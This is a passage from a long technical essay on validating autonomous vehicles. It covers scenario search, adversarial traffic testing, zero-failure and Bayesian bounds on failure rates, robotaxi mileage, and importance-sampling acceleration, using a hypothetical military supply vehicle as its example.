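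Testers also choose the denominator of the coverage rate. The team with a million tests and ten parameters could raise its coverage from 0.01% to 100% by leaving out seven parameters, without making the vehicle any safer. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 and listed coverage and the explosion of the scenario space among the open problems. Zhang and colleagues knew of no method that could completely define an operational domain, so nobody can say what full coverage of one would be.

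A scenario can also run without the intended test taking place. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this problem "closed-loop drift." Suppose a simulated truck is set to pull out in front of the supply vehicle at a fixed moment. If the supply vehicle has already slowed for a pothole, the truck pulls out too far ahead to test it. The run still counts as a pass, and the region around that point counts as covered. The proposed remedy is to adjust the other vehicles during the run so that the intended encounter still occurs.

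### Human operators and software adversaries

Another way to widen the search is to add people, whose behavior is hard to predict. IMPACT, the framework in *From Optimizable to Interactable* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), lets operators interfere with a running test that mixes physical and simulated vehicles. Someone wearing a mixed-reality headset can put an obstacle wherever they look, disable a roadside sensor or make a car break down. Others drive cars in the test from driving simulators. Dong and colleagues argue that AI-generated scenarios don't capture how unpredictable people are.

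The experiment is more modest than the framework. It used a 9 by 5 meter model road network, at a scale of 1:14, and a line of eight physical and virtual vehicles. Four people drove some of the vehicles, and a standard cruise-control algorithm drove others. A fifth person made the lead vehicle brake whenever they chose. The automated vehicles damped the disturbance, while the human drivers reacted late and overcorrected. Some gaps shrank below 5 meters, and some vehicles collided. The collisions caused no damage because physical and virtual vehicles were interspersed in the line.

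The person with the headset decided only when to brake. The software set everything else, including a slowdown from about 10 to 1 km/h over roughly nine seconds, which is much gentler than an emergency stop. A random number generator could have chosen the braking times just as well. The four drivers contributed more, because their delays did not come from a formula. But the system also checks every command and is meant to block sudden steering changes, among other things, so it may filter out some of the unusual behavior that people were included to provide.

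*VP-AutoTest* uses an adversarial program that receives the tested vehicle's position, speed and acceleration and controls some of the cars around it, which can be real or simulated. These cars overtake aggressively, straddle lanes or brake suddenly, and the program makes them more aggressive if the tested vehicle handles them well. With these adversaries, the share of hazardous events (those less than 2.5 seconds from a collision) rose from 2.64% to 5.80%. In one case the tested vehicle turned left in front of an oncoming car that had sped up from 9 to 12 km/h. In another it left too little room while merging, and the two cars sideswiped each other.

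More aggressive traffic is bound to be more dangerous, so the higher share is weak evidence about the vehicle. It would be stronger evidence if a competent driver could have avoided the danger. In their study of autopilots, Li and colleagues use the term "false rejection" for cases where a vehicle fails a test that no vehicle with the same brakes and steering could pass.

Hao and colleagues found that adversaries with no incentive to drive naturally can produce absurd crashes, such as two cars colliding rear to rear. They trained theirs to imitate recorded human drivers as well as to cause trouble, and report a 44% gain in efficiency over a baseline. However, such adversaries stay close to the recorded driving, which an enemy facing the supply vehicle would have no reason to do.

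The most revealing failure in *VP-AutoTest* came from a test of cooperation, for which the paper mentions no adversary. Three real and three simulated vehicles crossed an intersection using a method that had worked well in simulation. After about four seconds, one of them stopped abruptly in the middle. Another vehicle had slowed more gently than it did in simulation, because comfort counts for more in real vehicles, and this triggered an emergency response. All six still crossed safely. The stop was emergent behavior that depended on a feature of real vehicles the simulation had represented badly.

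In practice, the platform's "parallel deduction" is used to find false alarms, in which a safety driver took over unnecessarily. After a takeover, a simulator continues the scene as if the software had kept control. In the published example, the software completed its left turn in simulation because the simulated oncoming car slowed down. This doesn't show that the takeover was unnecessary unless a real driver would have slowed down too.

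Neither project reports how many of its failures were new. IMPACT reports one experiment with collisions, and *VP-AutoTest* describes two adversarial cases and the unexpected stop. To show that these methods find failures that other methods miss, the researchers would have to run an ordinary search on the same vehicle with the same number of tests, then compare the distinct causes of failure each method finds.

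### Scenarios from language models

Large language models can also propose scenarios. Many published systems use them to translate ordinary descriptions into something a simulator can run. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes ChatScene, a system in which GPT-4 turns descriptions of dangerous situations into scripts in languages such as Scenic, which is designed for describing scenes. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) also builds on Scenic and notes that earlier attempts produced syntax errors and logical contradictions.

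*Txt2Sce* (2025) shows how such a system multiplies scenarios. The system starts from written reports and uses five kinds of block: weather, other road users, traffic signals, events and obstacles. It creates variants of each block and adds the blocks in that order, keeping the partial scenarios too. With three variants of each block, this gives 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 scenarios, before the system removes near-duplicates. Nobody wrote most of these scenarios down, but all of them are built from the same 15 variants.

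In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a language model drafts a formal description of a driving encounter, and other programs check it, compute the movements and monitor the result. Independent checks found 203 of the 204 accepted scenarios valid. The scenarios made learned planners fail where failure was avoidable, which addresses the concern about rejecting a system for failures it could not have avoided. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public data could express. These types come from a US road-safety agency's list, so the search found new instances of situations already known to lead to crashes.

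A language model could still suggest a factor that the engineers had missed. If asked what people carry along village roads, it might well mention the corrugated roofing that the supply vehicle's designers overlooked, because people have written about such things. The designers would still have to build it with the right weight and reflections, and even simple objects can be hard to simulate. Bulat and colleagues, whose system plans scenarios from written requests, began with 23 candidate objects for their roadside test. Two failed the preliminary checks, and seven others passed every check but tipped over, rolled, sank or fell through the road when the simulation started.

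So language models can add factors in principle, but the systems described here mostly recombine what a simulator already contains.

### Which senses of "beyond" each method reaches

| Method | Unlisted combinations | Factors missing from the model | Changes after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-long testing (Ge and colleagues) | Yes, within the chosen parameters | No | Only by testing again |
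| IMPACT (Dong and colleagues) | Yes, but few per session | Possibly, through human drivers and physical vehicles | Only by testing again |
| *VP-AutoTest* | Yes | Yes, in one reported case | Only by testing again |
| Language-model generators | Yes | Only if engineers build what the model suggests | Only by testing again |

The entries describe what each method can find but don't estimate how rare the remaining failures are. Any missing factor that a method can expose comes from outside the simulator, through a person, a physical machine or a text.

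Ge and colleagues intend testing to be life-long, and they expect testers to update the scenario library as a vehicle improves. Testers would have to discard old results as well as add new scenarios. If the spheres from an earlier version stay in place, the inner loop will steer new tests away from the regions where that version passed, even though a software update may have introduced new failures there.

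## How many failure-free tests does a rare-failure claim need?

An adaptive search can stop once it has covered enough of the scenario space, but the stopping rule for a trial meant to support a failure rate depends on how rare the failures have to be.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose every mission has the same unknown chance p of a dangerous failure, and no mission affects another. The chance that one mission ends safely is 1 − p, so the chance that n missions all end safely is

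(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers calculate this chance for a vehicle exactly at the permitted limit and require enough missions to bring it down to 5%. A vehicle worse than the limit would have an even smaller chance of a clean record. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, n is about 3/p. So n failure-free missions support an upper limit on p of about 3/n at 95% confidence.

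The supply vehicle's limit is one failure in 10,000 missions, for which the exact formula gives 29,956 failure-free missions. Twenty vehicles each making three runs a day would need about 500 days to complete them. At 99% confidence, the number of missions rises to about 46,000.

Vehicles that meet the requirement can also fail the trial. One that fails once in 20,000 missions, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 missions without a failure. Even a vehicle with a tenth of the permitted failure rate would fail the trial about a quarter of the time.

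Testers can be fairer to good vehicles by allowing a failure, but the trial then takes longer. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, give the general formula. For at most one failure, the chance is

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

A trial that allows one failure needs about 47,400 missions to limit the chance of passing a vehicle at the maximum acceptable failure rate to 5%. That is roughly 17,500 more missions than a failure-free trial needs. Allowing two failures raises the total to about 63,000. A vehicle with one-tenth of that failure rate would pass the 47,400-mission trial 92% of the time.

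The testers have to choose the rule in advance. If they plan for 29,956 missions but extend the trial to 47,400 whenever they see one failure, a vehicle whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6% overall chance of passing instead of 5%.

### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes that the missions come from the operational distribution. If the army runs all 29,956 in the dry season, the result provides little evidence about the failure rate in mud.

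It also assumes that the results are independent. Suppose the 20 vehicles always travel in one convoy, so the same low sun blinds either all their cameras or none. In the worst case, 20 failure-free results then count as only one, so 29,956 missions count as about 1,500 and support a limit of only 1 in 500. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, regard independence as at best an approximation for a driving system's successive decisions, which are often linked in time.

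Finally, the vehicle must stay the same throughout. If engineers repair it after a failure, the earlier missions describe a different vehicle.

Adaptive testing deliberately departs from the operational distribution and uses earlier results to choose the next test. If the loop also retrains the vehicle, later tests examine a different vehicle from earlier ones. The number of adaptive tests therefore cannot simply serve as n in the formula.

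Passing these harder tests would count for more than completing ordinary missions if every possible defect in the vehicle were at least as likely to show up in the search as in service. A search that never covers some situations cannot meet that condition.

Even the number of failures can be uncertain. Salako and Muhammad give an invented example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, of which two are unnecessary interventions and two are missed dangers. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. If the log records four errors but not their types, an assessor who tries to interpret it cautiously may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

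### When the limit is too strict for testing

Thirty thousand missions are expensive but possible. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined much stricter requirements, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. The expected wait for a failure is more than 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

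Finding and repairing faults, then extrapolating the improvement, does not necessarily avoid the wait. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

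*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why such progress slows down. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less. In the paper's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

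Redundancy is another possible way around the problem. If two camera systems each miss one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are difficult for every version of a program. Suppose 1% of encounters are difficult, and each camera system misses one person in ten in those encounters and nobody in the others. Each misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters, 100 times as often as if their errors were independent.

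Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For an extremely reliable system, testers would have to measure these joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

Cars face a less extreme version of the problem. Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. The formula above then gives

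n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and it would have to do so without a single death. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as safe as human drivers. If the cars' death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, a trial would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

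Claims about less serious events require far fewer test miles. The human rate of reported injuries was 77 per 100 million miles, and supporting a claim to match it takes only 3.9 million failure-free miles. Whether test driving can support a certificate therefore depends heavily on what the authority counts as a failure. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries, and they recommend combining other methods with pilot studies.

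### Adding evidence from before the trial

The main reply to these results is that an assessor usually knows more about a vehicle than its test record shows. Engineers may have verified its emergency brake or built similar vehicles before. Bayesian inference expresses such knowledge as a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates. Updating the prior with the test results gives a probability that the vehicle meets the limit. The 95% in the zero-failure bound instead describes how often the trial would reject a vehicle whose failure rate is exactly at the limit.

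Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian inference to show that an observer who starts with no useful knowledge and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To conclude after those 1,000 hours that the system has an even chance of surviving a million, the observer must have been nearly that confident before the test.

The prior is also hard to defend. A complete distribution contains far more detail than anyone knows, and those details can determine the result when a test produces few or no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example 90% confidence that the vehicle meets an engineering goal stricter than the required limit. Infinitely many priors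 fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable result.

If there are no failures, the least favorable prior has only two possible failure rates. Either the vehicle just meets the goal, ε, or its rate is barely above the limit, p, where testing has the most trouble exposing it. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal, then after n failure-free missions the confidence that the vehicle meets the limit is at least

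θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's example, with the goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the cars meet this goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough to support a claim that they match the human fatality rate. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

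The next table applies the same formula to the supply vehicle. The goal is one failure in a million missions, again 100 times stricter than the limit, and the army wants 95% confidence that the vehicle meets the limit.

| Prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal | Failure-free missions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 51,900 |
| 50% | about 29,700 |
| 80% | about 15,700 |
| 90% | about 7,500 |
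| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows how much the required number of missions depends on the prior. An assessor who is already 95% confident that the vehicle meets the stricter goal needs no trial. Starting at 90% confidence instead of 80% cuts the requirement by more than 8,000 missions, but few people could say which figure better describes their knowledge.

A high prior therefore needs evidence of its own. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest simulations, verification of simple safety subsystems, and the record of similar systems. Relying on similar systems takes a lot of evidence. Under a rule that Littlewood and Strigini give for an observer who starts out ignorant, n successes in n earlier projects justify a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed. To reach 90%, the army would need eight comparable vehicles that all met the goal of one failure in a million missions. Showing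 that even one vehicle met that goal takes about three million failure-free missions under the zero-failure bound.

The simple subsystems look more promising. An emergency brake that stops for any large object ahead needs no learned function, so engineers may be able to verify it with conventional methods. The argument then depends on the brake and covers only the failures the brake can prevent.

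A failure during the trial can also cancel the benefit of a strong prior. Suppose the best rate the supply vehicle's hardware allows is one dangerous failure in ten million missions. With 90% prior confidence, a single failure raises the requirement from 7,500 missions to about 76,600, more than the 47,400 required without a prior. The failure changes the least favorable assumption. A vehicle as good as the hardware allows would almost certainly not have failed, so the failure is strong evidence for the alternative, that the vehicle's failure rate is just above the limit.

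No single prior is therefore cautious for every purpose. Zhao, Salako and colleagues show that a worst-case prior designed for one question, such as the average failure rate, gives unjustifiably optimistic results when reused for another. They also point out that their method cannot support a failure rate lower than the stated goal, however many failure-free miles are driven, unless the assessor can justify a further prior belief.

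### Carrying confidence to a new version

Developers rarely leave a learning-enabled system unchanged for as long as these trials take. Zhao, Salako and colleagues therefore ask how much of version A's record can count for version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, then after 69 million failure-free miles on A, B needs none of its own. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed.

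The seemingly paradoxical last result arises because the 69 million miles for A rested on a strong belief that A met the goal, whereas the assessor has said only that B is probably no worse than A. A's record can do little to remove the remaining 20% doubt, because it contains no miles driven by B.

After 7,500 failure-free missions on the supply vehicle's old version, the same calculation requires about 2,100 missions on the new one at 99% confidence and 19,300 at 80%. At 60 runs a day, even 2,100 missions take five weeks. A testing loop that retrained the vehicle every week would produce new versions faster than the army could collect evidence for them.

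*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* cites two recent studies by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and others on using a system's record from before a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that has a record from autumn and winter and will now operate in spring and summer. The paper combines the old record with weighted new evidence and the assessor's belief that the new conditions are no worse than the old. This reduces the amount of new testing required.

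But someone still has to justify that belief. For the supply vehicle, spring might bring less ice and many more children on the road. A software update can be equally hard to judge. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do. They also warn that some large programs eventually reach a point where another repair is as likely to make them worse as better.

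### What robotaxi mileage can establish

Robotaxis now provide far more driving data than any pre-deployment trial did, but the early evidence was thin. In *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues analyzed Waymo's first million miles on public roads without anyone behind the wheel. They found no reported injuries and two collisions comparable to those in a national database of more serious crashes. At the injury rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average 0.77 injuries over the same distance and have none about 46% of the time. The lack of reported injuries was therefore encouraging but could not show that the cars were safer than human drivers.

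By 2026 Waymo had driven much farther, 220.6 million miles according to NetChoice's *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn't Human*. NetChoice is a trade group that promotes the technology, so its figure is useful here only as a measure of exposure. At the 2013 national rates, human drivers would cause about 170 reported injuries and 2.4 deaths over that distance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 161 million miles are enough to detect a 20% reduction in injuries with 80% probability. Waymo's mileage is therefore enough to detect a moderate reduction in injuries if the comparison is fair. It may not be, because Waymo drives in particular cities, while the national rate includes motorcycles and country roads.

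Deaths remain harder to assess. Even if nobody had died in those 220.6 million miles, we could be only 91% confident that the cars' death rate was no higher than the human rate in 2013. Developers also update the cars while the miles accumulate, so the total covers several versions. Adding their miles together assumes that the updates did not make the cars more dangerous.

Above all, Waymo exposed passengers and other road users to the risk while it collected the evidence. An army could gather evidence the same way. If it sent out 200 supply vehicles twice a day, they would complete 30,000 missions in 75 days. But if the true failure rate were one in 1,000 missions, they would have about 30 dangerous failures unless someone intervened.

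Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to limit this risk through staged deployment, in which operation expands as the record of safe driving grows. The early stages would still depend heavily on pre-deployment evidence. Without that evidence, a fleet that has completed 1,000 missions safely has only an even chance of completing the next 1,000 without a failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini's rule.

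## Can accelerated simulation replace those tests?

Long trials are slow because almost every mission is uneventful. A simulator can shorten them by running many missions at once. If one simulated supply run takes an hour, 1,000 processors would finish 30,000 runs in 30 hours. The simulator can also skip most of the uneventful missions and concentrate on dangerous situations. Skipping them matters most when the limit is far stricter than the supply vehicle's, or when every test needs a real vehicle. But it changes how often each situation occurs in the tests, so the raw results no longer give a failure rate.

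### Testing danger more often, then correcting for it

Importance sampling makes the correction. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, set it out for vehicle tests. Let P(x) be the chance of situation x in actual use, q(x) its chance in the accelerated test, and F(x) the chance that the vehicle fails in it. The failure rate is

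p = Σ P(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × F(x)

The two sums are equal because q(x) cancels. The tester can therefore draw n situations according to q and estimate

p ≈ (1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × F(xᵢ)

F is 1 if the vehicle fails in a given run and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio P/q is the run's weight, so a failure in a situation that is 500 times as common in the test as in use counts as 1/500 of a failure.

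Suppose the supply vehicle meets a person standing against a low sun in one mission in 1,000, and hits the person in one of every 50 such meetings. Two missions in 100,000 then end in this kind of collision. In 10,000 ordinary simulated missions, the tester should expect 0.2 of these collisions and will probably see none. If half of the 10,000 runs include the meeting, the expected number rises to 100. Each collision has a weight of (1/1,000) / (1/2) = 0.002, so together they count as 0.2 failures in 10,000 runs, or 2 in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need five million missions, 500 times as many, to produce 100 collisions.

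This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true rate, provided two conditions hold. The tester must know P, and q must be above zero, however small, for every possible situation in which the vehicle can fail.

### Training traffic to create dangerous moments

A drive through traffic involves many maneuvers by other vehicles, and the drive's weight is the product of the weights of those the test altered. Suppose each altered maneuver has a weight of 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The drive's weight still averages 1, but its variance is about 8 after ten altered maneuvers and about five billion after 100, so a handful of runs with enormous weights would determine the result.

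In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) describe a second difficulty, which affects attempts to learn a better q. Dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them, so a program trained on all the data receives mostly noise. They calculate that if one event in a million is critical, removing the uncritical data can reduce the variance of the signal that guides training by a factor of at least a million. The calculation rests on a simplifying assumption that they expect to hold mainly early in training.

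Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, dealt with the first difficulty by altering very few maneuvers. They built a model of ordinary highway traffic from recordings made in Michigan. Every second, each simulated vehicle changes lanes to the left or right or picks one of 31 levels of acceleration, as often as the recorded drivers did. A program rates each possible maneuver by its criticality:

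criticality = how often drivers do it × the chance that it leads to a crash with the tested vehicle

The team treated the tested vehicle as a black box, so they calculated the second factor using a surrogate, a standard model of how vehicles follow one another and change lanes. At a critical moment, the program picks the surrounding vehicle with the highest total and makes its dangerous maneuvers more likely. The others keep driving as in the recordings. The program altered about six maneuvers per mile, less than 2% of those made near the tested vehicle.

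Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained a neural network to set the probability of the dangerous maneuver between 0.1% and 99.9%. The network earned a higher reward when its tests produced a less variable estimate. To overcome the curse of rarity, the researchers removed the moments when nothing the surrounding traffic did would noticeably affect the chance of a crash, and joined up the rest. This removed 99.78% of the time steps in their basic experiment.

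In that experiment the tested vehicle crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 accelerated runs, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. The team compared how many tests each method needed to estimate the rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. Ordinary testing takes about 30 crashes to reach that precision.

| Test | Ordinary tests needed | Accelerated tests needed | Approximate factor |
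|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, simulated rule-based vehicle on a highway | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021, simulated learned vehicle on a highway | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023, simulated, 400 m of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023, simulated, 25 km of three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| 2023, simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
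| 2023, real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023, real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The surrogate in the 2021 study came from the same standard models as the rule-based vehicle, which may have helped. But the gain was larger for the learned vehicle, so the surrogate evidently doesn't have to closely match the vehicle being tested.

### The tests with a real car

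The last two rows of the table show virtual-real tests. A Lincoln hybrid running Autoware, an open-source driving program, drove on a 4 km highway loop and at Mcity, an urban test track at the University of Michigan. All the surrounding traffic was virtual, so the car could collide with it repeatedly without damage. The simulator received the car's position by radio and moved the virtual vehicles in response, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds.

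Acceleration factors above 100,000 need qualification. With the full traffic model, even the accelerated method would have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for a university team. The team therefore used a simplified model on the track, and both the crash rate and the acceleration factor apply to that model. The factor also compares a real trial with a calculation, because nobody drove the 25 million ordinary tests. The car's software received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio instead of having to recognize them, so the tests examined how the car planned and steered but not its perception, the learned function that matters most in the supply vehicle.

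Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* said the method can reduce test miles by 99.99%. Tsinghua University's *Accelerated crash tests for autonomous vehicles* was more cautious, saying it remained to be seen how far national authorities would accept such results in place of real-world tests. In 2019, Feng and colleagues had themselves called on-road testing "still irreplaceable before deployment," though they expected good scenarios to reduce the amount needed.

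More recent projects have focused more on finding failures, or on improving the vehicle, than on estimating a failure rate. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) tests simulated vehicles at intersections, lane changes and highway merges, in traffic whose aggressiveness testers can adjust. As with *VP-AutoTest*, the share of hazardous events in such traffic gives a failure rate only after someone weights each event by how often real drivers behave that way. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as a way to expose failures. Feng's group has since applied dense learning to making vehicles safer, in a 2026 article cited by *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026).

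### How an accelerated test can miss the main danger

In the supply vehicle example, the collisions against a low sun form failure region A, with a probability of 2 in 100,000 missions. The vehicle could also have a failure region B. In 3 of every 10,000 missions, a tractor towing a low trailer would turn off the road ahead, and the vehicle would hit the trailer because its camera system tracked the tractor but overlooked the trailer. The true failure rate would then be 3.2 in 10,000, about three times the limit.

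The simulator can produce this scene. But the surrogate handles trailers correctly, so the program that picks the tests treats the scene as harmless and favors scenes with pedestrians and low sun. As a result, region B comes up only once in a million runs. After 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that the testers have not seen it. Their estimate is close to 2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 10%, and the vehicle appears to be five times better than the army requires.

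The estimator is still unbiased, because its underestimates and overestimates cancel when averaged over all possible trials. In the 1% of trials that reach region B, that one failure has a weight of 300 and raises the estimate to about 3%, nearly 100 times the true rate. But an authority sees only one trial, and it will almost certainly be one in which the vehicle passes. Ordinary simulation would have done better here, since 10,000 ordinary missions have a 95% chance of including region B at least once.

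Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that the usual checks may not reveal that a test has missed a way to fail. The reported error is calculated from the variation among the failures the test found, so it doesn't account for regions the test never visited. In one numerical example with two separate ways to fail, a simple version of a standard method found only one. Its estimate of the failure probability was about 50% too low, while its reported error was mostly below 5%.

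Feng's team had a related problem in 2023. When the network trained on tests it had chosen itself, the resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate. A network that never selects a dangerous maneuver never learns that the maneuver causes crashes, and Feng and colleagues warn that training can even favor hiding crashes that are hard to evaluate. They solved this by collecting training data with a fixed rule, which chose the dangerous maneuver 1% of the time and otherwise followed natural driving.

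They also checked the basic experiment against 234 million ordinary simulated tests, and the rates of the different crash types agreed within the precision of the check. This is good evidence that the method didn't miss any common type of crash. At the measured rate, however, those tests would contain only about 37 crashes, so the check could have missed a type that causes a few percent of them. Repeating the check for each new vehicle would also use up the time that acceleration was supposed to save.

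A less demanding precaution is to mix some natural behavior into the accelerated test, as the 2021 study did. Suppose a tenth of the supply vehicle's runs are ordinary missions. Region B then comes up in at least 3 of every 100,000 runs. A test of 10,000 runs would have a 74% chance of missing it, while a test of 100,000 runs would have a 95% chance of including it. By the zero-failure bound, ruling out any unseen region as large as the limit requires about 30,000 ordinary missions, or about 300,000 runs in all.

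That is feasible in simulation for the supply vehicle. It also means that acceleration does not help with failures the search did not anticipate. Acceleration makes the estimate for the known regions more precise, but the ordinary missions still provide the protection against unknown ones. For a limit as strict as the human rate of road deaths, the ordinary missions alone would again require hundreds of millions of miles.

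The mixture in the 2021 study protects less than this because it is applied separately at each critical moment rather than once for a whole run. With half of the choices left to natural behavior, a failure that requires natural maneuvers at five critical moments in a row could be up to 32 times rarer in the test than on the road.

### A certificate against missed regions

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper limit on the failure rate, to guarantee that an accelerated test doesn't underestimate it. When a tested situation ends safely, they treat all milder situations as safe too, and they count every situation not cleared this way as a possible failure. They then use a neural network to draw a smoother boundary around the uncleared region, which may include some cleared situations but never leaves out uncleared ones. They use importance sampling to estimate the probability of everything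 inside that boundary, concentrating runs around the most likely point in each part of the region.

If the first stage finds too little, the certified limit is too high, which errs on the side of safety. The guarantee assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if the vehicle fails in some situation, it also fails in every situation that is at least as extreme in all respects.

Learned systems can violate this assumption. If glare hides pedestrians only when the sun is between 7 and 8 degrees high, as in the earlier example, a pass at 6 degrees would count every higher sun position as safe, including the dangerous ones. The driving program TFv6 was similarly inconsistent with obstructions in its lane. The assumption closely resembles the "rationality" that Li, Sifakis and colleagues found missing in most of the autopilots they tested. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee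 fails without the assumption, and suggest transforming the parameters into ones for which it holds. To do that for a camera system, engineers would need to know a good deal about how the system fails.

The method is also hard to scale to more parameters. Arief and colleagues tested it with two parameters and with 15. In the larger case, an automated vehicle followed one human-driven car for 60 seconds while that car's acceleration changed at random every four seconds. To judge whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, the method needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds of computing, compared with an estimated 3.7 months for ordinary simulation. But one part of their theoretical bound on the excess shrinks only with the d-th root of the number of first-stage tests, where d is the number of parameters. Halving that part takes roughly four times as many tests with two parameters and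 about 33,000 times as many with 15. The method may perform much better in practice than this bound, but highway traffic has far more than 15 parameters. In the 2023 study's search for difficult cases, for example, eight surrounding vehicles each chose one of 33 maneuvers ten times a second.

### Where the weights come from

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, also requires the tester to know the distribution of situations the vehicle will meet (P in the formula), although the vehicle itself may be a black box. Feng and colleagues likewise use "unbiased" to mean that their results have the same expected value as tests in their model of ordinary traffic. If that model is wrong about real traffic, the weighted results will reproduce the error.

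For road traffic, engineers can at least record P. The 2021 model used highway driving at 20 to 40 meters per second, in daylight, on dry roads, selected from a program that had logged 34.9 million miles. The selected data contained only about 14,000 lane changes. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) points out that traffic recordings often contain only typical behavior. In the 2021 model, a maneuver that no driver made in the recordings has a frequency of zero and counts as impossible. Sarkar and Czarnecki fill such gaps with assumptions from a theory of how drivers make decisions, and someone then has to check those assumptions.

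*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) aims to estimate the probability of danger "under standard traffic conditions." Combat has no such standard conditions. An army can record how often situations arise in exercises and past wars, but an enemy who learns how the supply vehicle fails will deliberately change those frequencies. If the enemy arranges for someone to stand against the low sun in one mission in ten, instead of one in 1,000, region A alone produces a failure in one mission in 500, 20 times the limit.

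A defender of accelerated testing could answer that the army doesn't need to know the distribution, only how far it might shift. Suppose that no situation becomes more than K times as common in war as in exercises. If w′ᵢ and wᵢ are the shares of each situation in war and in exercises, then

p(war) = Σ w′ᵢpᵢ ≤ K × Σ wᵢpᵢ = K × p(exercises)

With K = 10, the vehicle meets its limit in war if it fails less than once in 100,000 exercise missions. The zero-failure bound requires about 300,000 failure-free missions to show this, and a simulator could run that many. The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on a list of dangerous situations.

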